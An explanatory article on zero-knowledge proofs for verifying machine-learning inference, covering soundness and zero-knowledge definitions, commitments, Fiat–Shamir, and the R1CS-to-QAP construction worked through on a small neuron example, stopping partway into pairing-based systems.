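# Zero-knowledge proofs from arithmetised computations (R1CS, QAP, QSP and QRP) and their use in verifying machine learning

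## Provers, verifiers and the algebra they use

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. General-purpose versions were too slow to use until the 2010s, when they became practical for small computations. Researchers now apply them to neural networks under the name zkML. The prover rewrites a computation as polynomial equations over a finite set of numbers, a step called arithmetisation, then shows that it has numbers that solve them.

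A company may sell access to a language model while keeping secret its weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A user sends a prompt x and gets back an answer y. The company could quietly serve a smaller model than the one the user paid for, or one with more coarsely rounded weights, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such substitutions as hard to detect from outside. *zkComposer* (2026) observes that publishing the weights would let users rerun the model and compare answers, but would also give the model away. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company keeps its weights secret and attaches to y a short string of data, which the user checks in milliseconds to seconds. None of the four vendors reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers such proofs, and generating them for frontier models still takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

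### The claim

The company is the prover here and the user the verifier. The company claims:

> I know weights W matching commitment c such that f(W, x) = y.

The function f is the model's architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that turns weights and an input into an output. The company published the commitment c, a short fingerprint of the weights, beforehand. The statement is everything both sides can see (f, c, x and y). The witness is everything the prover keeps secret: the weights W, the random numbers used to make c, and usually every intermediate value of the computation.

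Other claims about models take the same form. In *Certified but Private* (2026), the statement is that a network is locally robust, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change its answer. In *ZKBoost* (2026), the witness is a dataset and the model that a named training algorithm produces from it. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) note in *Jolt Atlas* that a zkML proof may hide the input, or even the architecture, along with the weights.

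Without the commitment c, the claim would be almost worthless, because anyone can find *some* weights that produce y from x. For example, if the network's last layer adds a constant, a provider can set that constant to y and every other weight to zero. The commitment must therefore be fixed before any request arrives, and someone must tie it to the model the user was promised. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) assigns this to a trusted registrar, which validates the model's declared structure, commits to each table of weights and publishes a model identifier in advance. The public statement contains the model identifier, a request identifier, the encoded input, some correction values and the claimed output. The request identifier incorporates a number used only once, so a provider cannot pass off an old proof as a new one. The weights are public in this design, so the proof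 hides nothing, but it saves the client from running the model.

### The security definitions

In an interactive proof, the two parties exchange messages, the verifier chooses its questions at random, and at the end it accepts or rejects. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) gives the standard definitions. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does. Textbooks set that probability at 1/3, but the choice is arbitrary because repeating the protocol shrinks it. If the verifier accepts only when all 81 independent runs pass, the probability falls below 2^−128.

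Strictly speaking, a *proof* is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Convincing "proofs" of false statements do exist in an argument system, but finding one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Practical zkML systems are arguments, although almost everybody calls them proofs. Cryptographers accept the weaker guarantee because theoretical results make it unlikely that a system for arbitrary witness-checking problems can offer both soundness against unlimited provers and secrecy against unlimited verifiers.

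Soundness alone is not enough for the user of the language model, because it excludes only claims for which no witness exists. A fingerprint is far shorter than the weights, so an enormous number of weight sets share the same c, and one of them may well turn x into whatever y the company likes. The user needs to know that the company actually holds such weights, which requires a stronger property called *knowledge soundness*. Its definition uses an imaginary algorithm, the extractor, that can run the prover, rewind it to an earlier moment and ask it a different question. A system is knowledge-sound if, for every prover that convinces the verifier with non-negligible probability, an efficient extractor can recover a valid witness. Since the extractor is efficient, the prover could have computed that witness itself. The real verifier cannot rewind the prover, so it cannot learn the witness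 this way.

*Zero knowledge* is also defined using an imaginary algorithm, called the simulator. Given only the statement, the simulator must efficiently produce transcripts that look like those of real conversations between prover and verifier. If it can, the verifier could have written the conversation itself, and so learned nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. The distributions of real and simulated transcripts may be identical, so close that no test can tell them apart, or different in ways that no efficient test can detect. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing trained models, the auditor learns a single claimed value v and gets no access to weights, intermediate activations or training data. Zero knowledge does not hide what v or y itself reveals about the model.

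A proof is *succinct* if it is short and checking it takes much less work than redoing the computation. A succinct, non-interactive argument of knowledge is called a SNARK, or a zk-SNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

### Finite fields and interpolation

Proof systems need exact equality, which floating-point rounding would spoil, and numbers that stay a fixed size however long the computation runs. A finite field provides both. One example is the integers from 0 to 96, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by 97. In this field, 50 + 60 = 13, 12 · 20 = 46, and −1 equals 96. Division also works, because 97 is prime. Since 5 · 39 = 195 = 1, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 39, so 3/5 = 3 · 39 = 117 = 20, and multiplying back gives 5 · 20 = 100 = 3. Real systems use much larger primes. According to Xia and colleagues, field elements are about 256 bits wide in systems built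 on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits wide in recent small-field systems.

Polynomials over a field can store data. For any n values at n distinct points there is exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that passes through them. To store the list (1, 4, 2) at the points 0, 1 and 2, build for each point a polynomial that equals 1 there and 0 at the other two:

- δ₀(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)/2
- δ₁(X) = −X(X − 2)
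- δ₂(X) = X(X − 1)/2

The sum 1·δ₀ + 4·δ₁ + 2·δ₂ takes the values 1, 4 and 2 at X = 0, 1 and 2. Modulo 97, where 1/2 = 49, it equals q(X) = 46X² + 54X + 1. As a check, q(2) = 184 + 108 + 1 = 293 ≡ 2 (mod 97).

### The random-point test

Nearly everything in the field rests on one fact: two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points.

A non-zero polynomial of degree d over a field has at most d roots. Polynomicon, an online reference, proves this by induction. A non-zero constant has no roots, which settles d = 0. For larger d, if p has no roots, there is nothing to prove. If p has a root a, then p(X) = (X − a)·s(X), where s has degree d − 1. Any other root b satisfies (b − a)·s(b) = 0. In a field a product is zero only if one of its factors is, and b − a is not zero, so b is a root of s. By induction s has at most d − 1 roots, so p has at most d. Now let P and Q be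 different polynomials of degree at most d. Then P − Q is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, and its roots are the points where P and Q agree, so they agree at no more than d points.

The proof uses the field property in only one step, but the result fails without it. For example, the integers modulo 8 are not a field, since 2 · 4 = 0, and the degree-2 polynomial X² − 1 has four roots there: 1, 3, 5 and 7.

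To test whether P and Q are the same polynomial, a verifier picks one random r from the field F and compares P(r) with Q(r). If the polynomials are the same, the values always match. If not, the values differ with probability at least 1 − d/|F|. For example, if the last entry of the list above is corrupted, so that (1, 4, 2) becomes (1, 4, 3), the new polynomial differs from q by exactly δ₂, which vanishes only at 0 and 1. Changing one of the three entries therefore changes the polynomial's value at 95 of the 97 points in the field, and choosing any of those points as r exposes the error.

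In a realistic case, d might be 10^6, enough for an identity that combines about a million equations, and the field might have about 2^254 elements, the size that eid-privacy's *Schwartz Zippel* gives for a widely used elliptic curve. Since a million is just under 2^20, a false identity then passes the test with probability at most about 2^−234, less than one in 10^70. In a 31-bit field, the same test can fail about once in 2,000 tries, so designers have to repeat it or draw r from a larger field that contains the small one. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the bound d/|F| to polynomials in several variables, with d as the total degree.

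Rūsiņš Freivalds used the same idea in 1977 to check matrix products, which account for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Given n × n matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the verifier chooses a random r in F, forms the vector v = (1, r, r², …, r^(n−1)), and compares Cv with A(Bv). The entries of Cv and A(Bv) are polynomials in r whose coefficients are the rows of C and AB respectively, so the check misses a wrong row with probability at most (n − 1)/|F|. For n = 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, against 69 billion for schoolbook matrix multiplication.

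### Commitments

Freivalds's check requires the verifier to see all three matrices, which the user of a secret model cannot do. The random-point test also fails if the prover learns r too early, because the prover can then choose a false polynomial that has the correct value at r. A commitment solves both problems. The prover publishes a short value c before the verifier chooses r. The commitment is *hiding*, meaning that c reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, meaning that the prover cannot later open c to different data.

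Torben Pedersen's scheme, a standard example, uses a group of large prime order and two public elements g and h, chosen so that nobody knows the exponent s for which h = g^s. To commit to a number m, the prover draws a random z and publishes c = g^m · h^z. The factor h^z is a uniformly random group element, so c on its own is independent of m, and hiding is perfect. If a cheating prover could also open c as a different number m* with randomness z*, then g^(m−m*) = h^(z*−z), and the prover could compute s = (m − m*)/(z* − z), which would solve the discrete logarithm problem. No efficient method for that is known on ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could do it. A version with many generators, g₁, g₂ and so on, commits to a whole list at once. *zkLLMPoT* uses this to compress each row of a matrix into one group element, with fresh randomness for every row.

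The main alternative is the Merkle tree, which needs only a hash function. The prover hashes the data in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To reveal one entry, the prover sends that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a billion entries.

A prover can also show that it *could* open a Pedersen commitment without doing so, and the protocol is small enough to show the security definitions at work:

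1. The prover picks random numbers k and t and sends a = g^k · h^t.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge e.
3. The prover replies with m′ = em + k and z′ = ez + t, computed modulo the order of the group.
4. The verifier checks that g^(m′) · h^(z′) = c^e · a.

An extractor that rewinds the prover to step 2 and obtains replies m′₁ and m′₂ to two challenges e₁ and e₂ can compute m = (m′₁ − m′₂)/(e₁ − e₂), and z in the same way. So a prover that can answer must know the opening. A simulator picks e, m′ and z′ at random and solves the equation in step 4 for a. Its transcripts have the same distribution as real ones with an honest verifier, even though it does not use m. A cheating prover cannot do this in a live run, because it must send a before it receives e.

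SNARKs for large computations use *polynomial commitments*. The prover commits to a polynomial, the verifier sends a point r, and the prover returns the value at r with a short proof that the value belongs to the committed polynomial. This lets the verifier apply the random-point test without seeing the polynomials.

### Replacing the verifier's questions by hashes

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges. Anyone else who reads the transcript can't tell whether the two parties agreed on the challenges beforehand. A company would also find it awkward to run a live exchange for every answer it sells. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found the usual remedy in 1986. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement and every message it has sent so far, then publishes the transcript as a single message. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the transcript.

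The hash must cover all of that. If the prover could choose e freely in the protocol above, or derive it from something fixed such as the round number, it would know e before sending a and could forge a proof by working backwards as the simulator does. With e = hash(c, a), any change to a changes e unpredictably. Developers have sometimes left the statement out of the hash, which caused critical vulnerabilities.

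Hashing reduces security somewhat, because a cheating prover can make attempts in private. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 2^−60. Against a live verifier, 2^30 attempts at one per second would take more than 30 years and have only a one in a billion chance of success. Offline, the prover needs about 2^60 hash evaluations, and Thaler cites a 2020 estimate of $45,000 for nearly 2^64 of them on graphics processors. The usual advice for non-interactive arguments is therefore at least 100 or 128 bits of security. In a protocol with one challenge, computing T hashes raises a cheating prover's chance of success by at most a factor of roughly T. For the million-degree identity in the 254-bit field, 2^128 hashes would still leave a success probability of about 2^−106. With many rounds, the loss of security can be far worse, unless a prover in a losing position after one round is almost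 certain to still be in one after the next. Protocols based on sum-check, which many zkML systems use, have that property.

These bounds assume that the hash function is perfectly random. Theorists have built protocols that are secure under this assumption but insecure with every real hash function. The examples are contrived, though, and Thaler knew of no deployed protocol that anyone had broken this way.

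### Where arithmetisation came from

The technique of turning computations into polynomials comes from complexity theory. Over the numbers 0 and 1, "a and b" is the product ab, "not a" is 1 − a, and the equation a(a − 1) = 0 forces a to be 0 or 1, so a circuit of logic gates becomes a system of polynomial equations. Around 1990, researchers used this translation to prove IP = PSPACE, which means that interactive proofs can verify every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The PCP theorem followed, which showed that any conventional proof can be rewritten so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. Joe Kilian turned such probabilistically checkable proofs into short interactive arguments, and Silvio Micali made those non-interactive by hashing. These arguments remained theoretical because a direct implementation would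 have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. In 2013, Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues arithmetised the circuit directly, without probabilistically checkable proofs, in *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs without PCPs*, which reduced the proof to seven group elements. Their encoding for arithmetic circuits, the quadratic arithmetic program (QAP), combines all the equations of a computation into a single polynomial identity.

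## From a program to a polynomial identity: R1CS and QAP

A QAP starts from an arithmetic circuit, which is a program reduced to additions and multiplications. The circuit's gates are joined by wires, each carrying an element of a finite field F. Each gate adds or multiplies the values on its incoming wires and outputs the result. The circuit has no loops, so one pass from inputs to outputs computes every value.

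A neuron with two inputs will serve as the example throughout. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and squares the sum:

- m₁ = w₁ · x₁
- m₂ = w₂ · x₂
- y = (m₁ + m₂)²

The company's secret weights are w = (1, 2) and the user's input is x = (3, 1), so the output is y = (3 + 2)² = 25. The company wants to show that it knows weights that turn (3, 1) into 25. As a circuit, the neuron has four inputs, one addition gate and three multiplication gates. The squaring serves as the activation function, the non-linear step that follows the sum in a neural network. Most real networks use other functions, such as ReLU, which involve comparisons and require far more gates.

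### Turning a program into a circuit

A circuit has no loops, branches or memory lookups, and its wiring is the same for every input, so a compiler has to expand an ordinary program to turn it into a circuit. *Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) describes a compiler that does this for a subset of C. It copies the body of a loop once per iteration, so the maximum number of iterations must be fixed in advance. It also copies each function into every place that calls it. For a branch, the circuit computes both outcomes, u and v, and uses a bit b to select one of them as v + b(u − v), so the prover has to do the work for both branches every time.

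Memory is harder to handle, because if a program looks up an address that depends on its input, the circuit must allow for every possible address, and each lookup needs a number of gates proportional to the size of the array. In *Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2014) instead built a circuit that simulates a small processor with its own memory, using about 2,000 gates per processor step. They compared the two designs on two extreme programs. Multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices took 1,100 gates with the Pinocchio compiler and about ten million with the simulated processor. The other program made ten lookups, each at an address returned by the previous one, and for this the simulated processor needed fewer gates once the array had more than about 5,000 entries. A neural network resembles the matrix product, because its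 architecture fixes the sequence of operations in advance.

### Rank-1 constraint systems

The next step is to write the circuit as equations. Put every value that matters into one vector z, beginning with the constant 1. For the neuron:

z = (1, x₁, x₂, y, w₁, w₂, m₁, m₂) = (1, 3, 1, 25, 1, 2, 3, 2)

The first four entries are public, and the last four are the witness. Each constraint takes three sums of entries of z, with fixed coefficients, and requires the product of two of them to equal the third. A rank-1 constraint system (R1CS) with n constraints stores these coefficients in three matrices A, B and C, with one row per constraint and one column per entry of z. The vector z satisfies the system if

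(Az) ∘ (Bz) = Cz,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The neuron needs three constraints:

```
          1  x₁ x₂ y  w₁ w₂ m₁ m₂

    A  =  0  0  0  0  1  0  0  0      left factor:   w₁
          0  0  0  0  0  1  0  0                     w₂
          0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1                     m₁ + m₂

    B  =  0  1  0  0  0  0  0  0      right factor:  x₁
          0  0  1  0  0  0  0  0                     x₂
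          0  0  0  0  0  0  1  1                     m₁ + m₂

    C  =  0  0  0  0  0  0  1  0      product:       m₁
          0  0  0  0  0  0  0  1                     m₂
          0  0  0  1  0  0  0  0                     y
```

With the values above, Az = (1, 2, 5), Bz = (3, 1, 5) and Cz = (3, 2, 25). The three equations 1 · 3 = 3, 2 · 1 = 2 and 5 · 5 = 25 all hold.

The neuron's addition needs no separate constraint. The third rows of A and B each have a 1 under both m₁ and m₂, which gives the sum m₁ + m₂. Every constraint contains three weighted sums of entries of z, each of any length, so the coefficients can express additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. The leading 1 in z allows a sum to include added constants. For example, 7 + 2m₁ has coefficient 7 on the first entry and 2 on the seventh. A product of two variables is not linear, so it needs its own constraint.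 A product of three variables needs two constraints and an extra entry in z for the intermediate result.

The number of constraints therefore depends on which values are constants. If the company published its weights and wrote them into the matrices, w₁ · x₁ would be a multiplication by a constant, and the neuron would need only one constraint, (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = y. Keeping the weights secret raises the number to three. The input x is also public, but it must remain a variable because the same matrices must work for every request.

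Additions do not increase the number of constraints, but the prover still has to compute them. A sum of 4,096 terms puts 4,096 non-zero coefficients into a row, and the prover adds up those terms when it computes Az. According to *Quadratic Arithmetic Programs (QAPs) and Rank-1 Constraint Systems (R1CS)*, an online introduction, the number of non-zero coefficients in a well-built system with n constraints is proportional to n, so the prover can compute Az, Bz and Cz in linear time even though the full matrices have on the order of n² entries.

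The "rank 1" in the name refers to the product on the left of each equation. If a and b are corresponding rows of A and B, then (a·z)(b·z) = zᵀ(abᵀ)z, and the matrix abᵀ has rank 1. Gennaro and colleagues first introduced the polynomial version, QAPs. Srinath Setty and colleagues then rewrote QAPs with matrices, and the name R1CS dates from 2014.

### Bits, comparisons and division

The prover runs the program in the ordinary way and writes the values into z, and the R1CS equations only check them. So the prover can also include values that would be awkward to compute with additions and multiplications, as long as some equation can check them, and most of the standard devices rely on this.

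*Bits.* A single constraint, b(b − 1) = 0, forces b to be 0 or 1. Each logic gate on two bits also takes one constraint: "a and b" is ab, "a or b" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and "exactly one of a and b" is a + b − 2ab. Negation, 1 − a, needs no constraint. The results are bits whenever the inputs are, so they need no further check.

*Ranges.* Finite fields have no useful order (modulo 97, −1 is the same number as 96), so no polynomial equation directly expresses "a is small". To show that a lies between 0 and 2^k − 1, the prover supplies k values b₀, …, b_(k−1). k constraints check that these values are bits, and one more checks that b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2^(k−1)·b_(k−1) = a. Converting the bits back into a number needs no constraint of its own, because it is only a sum with constant coefficients.

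The range of numbers the bits can represent must fit inside the field. Modulo 97, seven bits can represent numbers up to 127, so the number 5 has two valid decompositions, the bits of 5 and the bits of 102. A dishonest prover could use either. A long computation can also silently wrap around the modulus. Parno and colleagues' compiler guards against this by tracking the width of every value. A sum of two k-bit numbers may need k + 1 bits, and a product may need 2k. When a value comes close to the 254 bits of the field, the compiler inserts a decomposition that cuts it back to the width of a C integer.

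*Comparisons.* Suppose a and b are already known to be k-bit numbers and the field has more than 2^(k+1) elements. A range check showing that a − b fits in k bits then proves that a ≥ b, using k + 1 constraints. If a were smaller than b, the difference would wrap around to a number close to the modulus, too large to fit in k bits. If the program needs the result as a bit, the prover decomposes a − b + 2^k into k + 1 bits, and the top bit is 1 exactly when a ≥ b. For example, with k = 4, comparing 12 with 9 gives 12 − 9 + 16 = 19, or 10011 in binary, and comparing 9 with 12 gives 13, or 01101. This takes k + 2 constraints, which is 34 for 32-bit numbers, or 100 if a and b also need range checks.

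*Division.* To compute u/v, the prover supplies the quotient q, and the constraint q · v = u checks it. If u and v are both zero, every q satisfies this constraint. To rule that out, the prover also supplies a value i with v · i = 1, which exists only if v is nonzero. A safe division therefore takes two constraints. This is division in the field, which programs rarely need. Modulo 97, for example, 7/2 is 52, because 2 · 52 = 104 = 7. For integer division, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and proves that u = qv + r with 0 ≤ r < v. With k-bit numbers and a field larger than 2^(2k), this takes one constraint for the product qv and range checks on q, r and v − 1 − r, for a total of 3k + 4 constraints.

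*Testing for zero.* A program may need a bit Y that is 0 when X = 0 and 1 otherwise. The prover supplies Y and another value M that satisfy X · M = Y and (1 − Y) · X = 0. If X = 0, the first constraint forces Y = 0. Otherwise, the second forces Y = 1, and the first then requires M to be the inverse of X. The same constraints can test whether two numbers are equal if X is set to their difference.

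| Operation | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Addition, or multiplication by a constant | 0 |
| Product of two variables | 1 |
| Assertion that two values are equal | 1 |
| Check that a value is a bit | 1 |
| Logic gate on two bits | 1 |
| Choice between two values by a bit | 1 |
| Assertion that a value is not zero | 1 |
| Field division | 2 |
| Zero test with a bit as the answer | 2 |
| Range check to k bits | k + 1 |
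| Comparison of two k-bit numbers with a bit as the answer | k + 2 |
| Integer division of k-bit numbers with remainder | 3k + 4 |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table determines which programs take little computation to prove. Of the seven applications that Parno and colleagues tested, polynomial evaluation and two kinds of matrix multiplication translated into small circuits. Image matching, shortest paths, a gas simulation and the hash function SHA-1 translated less efficiently because they rely on inequality comparisons and single-bit operations.

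### The neuron as one identity

An R1CS with a million constraints is a million separate equations. A QAP replaces them by one equation between polynomials, using interpolation as described in the previous section. Assign the points 1, 2 and 3 to the neuron's three constraints. Then find the polynomial A(x) that takes the values Az = (1, 2, 5) at those points, and do the same for Bz = (3, 1, 5) and Cz = (3, 2, 25):

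- A(x) = x² − 2x + 2
- B(x) = 3x² − 11x + 11
- C(x) = 12x² − 37x + 28

At x = 3, for example, these give 5, 5 and 25, the third constraint. The combination

P(x) = A(x)B(x) − C(x) = 3x⁴ − 17x³ + 27x² − 7x − 6

is zero at x = 1 because the first constraint holds, at x = 2 because the second does, and at x = 3 because the third does. A polynomial with these three roots is a multiple of the target polynomial t(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6. Long division gives the quotient H(x) = 3x + 1 with no remainder, so

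A(x)B(x) − C(x) = H(x)t(x).

At x = 10, the left side is 82 · 201 − 858 = 15,624, and the right side is 31 · 504 = 15,624. The coefficients are all integers, so the identity also holds modulo any prime.

Now suppose the company keeps the weights (1, 2) but claims that y = 26. The third entry of Cz becomes 26, which adds (x − 1)(x − 2)/2 to C(x). P(x) is still zero at 1 and 2, but at 3 it equals 25 − 26 = −1. Dividing P(x) by t(x) leaves the remainder −(x − 1)(x − 2)/2, so no polynomial H(x) satisfies the identity.

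As with any random-point test, the company must commit to its polynomials before it learns the point. Modulo 97, the false claim gives P(10) = 68, and t(10) = 19. A company that knew the point in advance could report H(10) = 24, because 24 · 19 = 456 ≡ 68 (mod 97). If it must first commit to an H of degree 1, the false claim passes the check at no more than four of the 97 possible points, because both sides of the identity have degree at most 4. With n constraints, it passes at no more than 2n − 2 points.

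The RareSkills tutorial *Quadratic Arithmetic Programs* describes the gain over R1CS as a constant-time test. The final comparison does take constant time, since it needs only two multiplications and a subtraction, but computing A(10) from scratch requires the secret vector z. The verifier must get values like A(10) another way, and proof systems built on QAPs are designed to supply them.

The identity shows only that some values satisfy the equations in the field. To reach y = 26 with different weights, the company would need (3w₁ + w₂)² = 26. This is impossible modulo 97, where 26 is not a square. Modulo 103, however, the weights (17, 0) work, because 51² = 2,601 = 26 + 25 · 103, so a proof of y = 26 would be valid. A commitment made beforehand stops the company from switching to those weights. Range checks prevent the wrap-around. If both weights are below 2^16, the true output for x =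 (3, 1) is below 2^36, so in a 254-bit field the constraints agree with ordinary integer arithmetic, in which 26 is not a square.

### The general definition

The neuron's polynomials came from the finished vectors Az, Bz and Cz, which depend on secret values. A QAP has to describe the program before anyone has run it, so it contains a separate polynomial for every column of every matrix. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the interpolation polynomials of the previous section, now built for the points 1, 2 and 3. The column of A for w₁ has a single 1, in the first row, and becomes δ₁. The column for w₂ becomes δ₂, and the columns for m₁ and m₂ both become δ₃. The prover then multiplies each by the matching entry of z and adds:

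A(x) = 1·δ₁ + 2·δ₂ + 3·δ₃ + 2·δ₃ = x² − 2x + 2

The neuron has 24 column polynomials, eight for each matrix, and 13 of them are zero because the variable never appears in that matrix. Large circuits also have many zero polynomials. Ben-Sasson and colleagues found that typically only about 52% of the polynomials for A, 15% for B and 71% for C are non-zero in their circuits, and they used this to reduce the data that the prover has to store.

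In the notation used here, the definition of Gennaro and colleagues reads as follows. A quadratic arithmetic program over a field F consists of three lists of polynomials, A₀, …, A_m, B₀, …, B_m and C₀, …, C_m, and a target polynomial t. Its size is m and its degree is the degree of t. For given values z₁, …, z_m, write

- A(x) = A₀(x) + z₁A₁(x) + … + z_m A_m(x)
- B(x) = B₀(x) + z₁B₁(x) + … + z_m B_m(x)
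- C(x) = C₀(x) + z₁C₁(x) + … + z_m C_m(x)

Suppose z₁, …, z_N are the inputs and outputs of a function f. The QAP computes f if these values are a correct assignment exactly when there are further values z_(N+1), …, z_m for which t(x) divides A(x)B(x) − C(x), meaning that A(x)B(x) − C(x) = H(x)t(x) for some polynomial H(x). In the neuron, the inputs and outputs are x₁, x₂, w₁, w₂ and y, and the further values are m₁ and m₂. The choice of which values a verifier may see is separate, and here the weights stay hidden.

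Gennaro and colleagues also prove that every arithmetic circuit has a small QAP, provided that each multiplication gate has two inputs and each output comes from a multiplication gate. The degree equals the number of multiplication gates, and the size equals that number plus the number of inputs. The neuron has three multiplication gates and four inputs, so its QAP has degree 3 and size 7. An output that comes from an addition can be multiplied by 1, which adds one constraint.

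The definition uses the same z in all three sums, and soundness depends on this. Suppose the company could use (m₁, m₂) = (11, 2) in A(x), (0, 2) in B(x) and the honest (3, 2) in C(x). The first two constraints would still hold, since their left sides involve only weights and inputs. The third would become 13 · 2 = 26, so the false output would pass the divisibility test. Gennaro and colleagues at first prevented this by adding constraints to the QAP. These raised the degree of a QAP with N inputs and outputs from d to 3d + 2N, which more than tripled the prover's work. Parno and colleagues later avoided this increase by checking consistency in the proof itself.

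### Why the two forms are equivalent

Let r₁, …, r_n be distinct points in a field F, one for each constraint of an R1CS over F. Let t(x) = (x − r₁)(x − r₂)…(x − r_n), and let A_j(x) be the polynomial of degree at most n − 1 whose value at r_i is the entry of A in row i and column j. The polynomials B_j(x) and C_j(x) are defined in the same way from B and C. With z₀ = 1, let A(x) = Σ_j z_j A_j(x), B(x) = Σ_j z_j B_j(x) and C(x) = Σ_j z_j C_j(x). Then z satisfies the R1CS if and only if t(x) divides P(x) = A(x)B(x) − C(x).

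1. The value of A(x) at r_i is the sum over j of z_j · A_j(r_i), which is row i of the matrix A multiplied by z. So A(r_i) = (Az)_i, and likewise B(r_i) = (Bz)_i and C(r_i) = (Cz)_i.
2. It follows that P(r_i) = (Az)_i · (Bz)_i − (Cz)_i. This is zero exactly when constraint i holds, so z satisfies the R1CS exactly when P is zero at all n points.
3. If P(x) = H(x)t(x), then P(r_i) = H(r_i) · 0 = 0 for every i, and all the constraints hold.
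4. Conversely, suppose that P is zero at all n points. As in the proof that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, P(x) = (x − r₁)P₁(x), and 0 = (r₂ − r₁)P₁(r₂) makes r₂ a root of P₁. Repeating the step for the remaining points shows that the whole product t(x) divides P(x).

The polynomials A(x) and B(x) have degree at most n − 1, so P has degree at most 2n − 2, and H has degree at most n − 2. In the neuron, with n = 3, H has degree 1.

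A QAP can also be converted back to an R1CS if its target polynomial has n distinct roots in F. The values of the QAP's polynomials at those roots form the three R1CS matrices, and the same four steps show that the two systems have the same solutions. Programmers can therefore write R1CS constraints and leave the conversion to software. Only the cancellation of r₂ − r₁ in step 4 needs a field. Quadratic ring programs make this cancellation work over rings through a careful choice of points, and quadratic span programs apply a similar divisibility test to Boolean circuits.

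### The cost of computing H

Only the prover has to find H, and must do so for every new proof. The prover interpolates A, B and C, multiplies A by B, subtracts C and divides by t. With schoolbook algorithms, the interpolation, multiplication and division each take on the order of n² field operations, about a trillion for a million constraints. Gennaro and colleagues reduce this to O(n log² n) with fast algorithms for evaluating and interpolating polynomials at many points. This is called quasi-linear, because the logarithm grows so slowly that doubling n only slightly more than doubles the work.

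A good choice of points saves another logarithm. Suppose F contains an element ω whose powers 1, ω, ω², …, ω^(n−1) are all different and for which ω^n = 1. These powers are the n-th roots of unity, and with them as the points r_i, the target polynomial is simply t(x) = x^n − 1. Modulo 97, the neuron could use 1, 35 and 61, each of which has the cube 1. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) converts between the coefficients of a polynomial and its values at such points in O(n log n) operations. The prover can then proceed in five steps:

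1. Compute Az, Bz and Cz, which are the values of A(x), B(x) and C(x) at the n points.
2. Apply three inverse FFTs to obtain the coefficients of the three polynomials.
3. Choose a non-zero g with g^n ≠ 1 and use three FFTs to evaluate the polynomials at the shifted points g, gω, …, gω^(n−1). At the original points, P and t are both zero, and dividing one by the other gives no information.
4. At every shifted point, t equals the same non-zero constant g^n − 1. Compute A · B − C there and divide by the constant, which gives n values of H.
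5. Apply one more inverse FFT to obtain the coefficients of H. Since H has degree at most n − 2, n values determine it.

For n = 2^20, a little over a million constraints, each of the seven transforms takes about 10.5 million multiplications, and the whole computation takes fewer than 100 million. The field must contain the roots of unity, so for the integers modulo a prime p, n must divide p − 1. Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore chose elliptic curves for which p − 1 is divisible by a large power of 2, where the FFT is simplest and fastest.

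At realistic sizes, schoolbook polynomial arithmetic takes far longer than the elliptic curve operations a proof also requires, even though each curve operation takes about a thousand times as long as a field operation. This is because the polynomial arithmetic grows quadratically, while the number of curve operations grows linearly. Parno and colleagues started with the schoolbook method because they assumed the curve operations would dominate, but they had to replace it with FFT-based multiplication and an interpolation method that takes O(n log² n) time. Even then, computing H remained the second-largest part of the prover's overhead.

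## From the polynomial identity to a short proof: Pinocchio and Groth16

The user must get values such as A(10) without seeing the secret weights, and the company must not know the evaluation point in advance. Pairing-based proof systems meet both conditions by hiding the point from everyone. A one-time setup picks a random number s, publishes its powers in disguised form and destroys s. The company can then evaluate its polynomials at s without learning s, and the user can check the identity on the disguised values.

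### Computing at a hidden point

The disguise uses a group, which is a set of elements with a multiplication that can always be undone. The groups in these systems have a prime number p of elements, and every element is a power g^k of one fixed element g, the generator. Multiplying two elements adds their exponents, so the exponents behave like the field of integers modulo p. Computing g^k from k is fast. Recovering k from g^k is the discrete logarithm problem, and Pedersen commitments also rely on its difficulty.

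For example, the powers of 16 modulo 389 form a group with 97 elements, so its exponents are the integers modulo 97. Suppose the setup draws s = 5. It publishes g = 16, g^s = 221 and g^(s²) = 142. The company needs g^(A(s)) for the neuron's polynomial A(x) = x² − 2x + 2, and it computes

142 · 221^(−2) · 16² = 370 (mod 389).

This is g^17, and A(5) is 17. The company used only the three published numbers. In such a small group it could find s by trying all the exponents, but real systems use groups of about 2^254 elliptic curve points.

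The company can form any sum of hidden values this way, but nobody knows how to get g^(uv) from g^u and g^v. The identity A(s)B(s) − C(s) = H(s)t(s) contains products of hidden values, so the verifier needs another tool. A pairing is a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, with

e(g^u, h^v) = e(g, h)^(uv).

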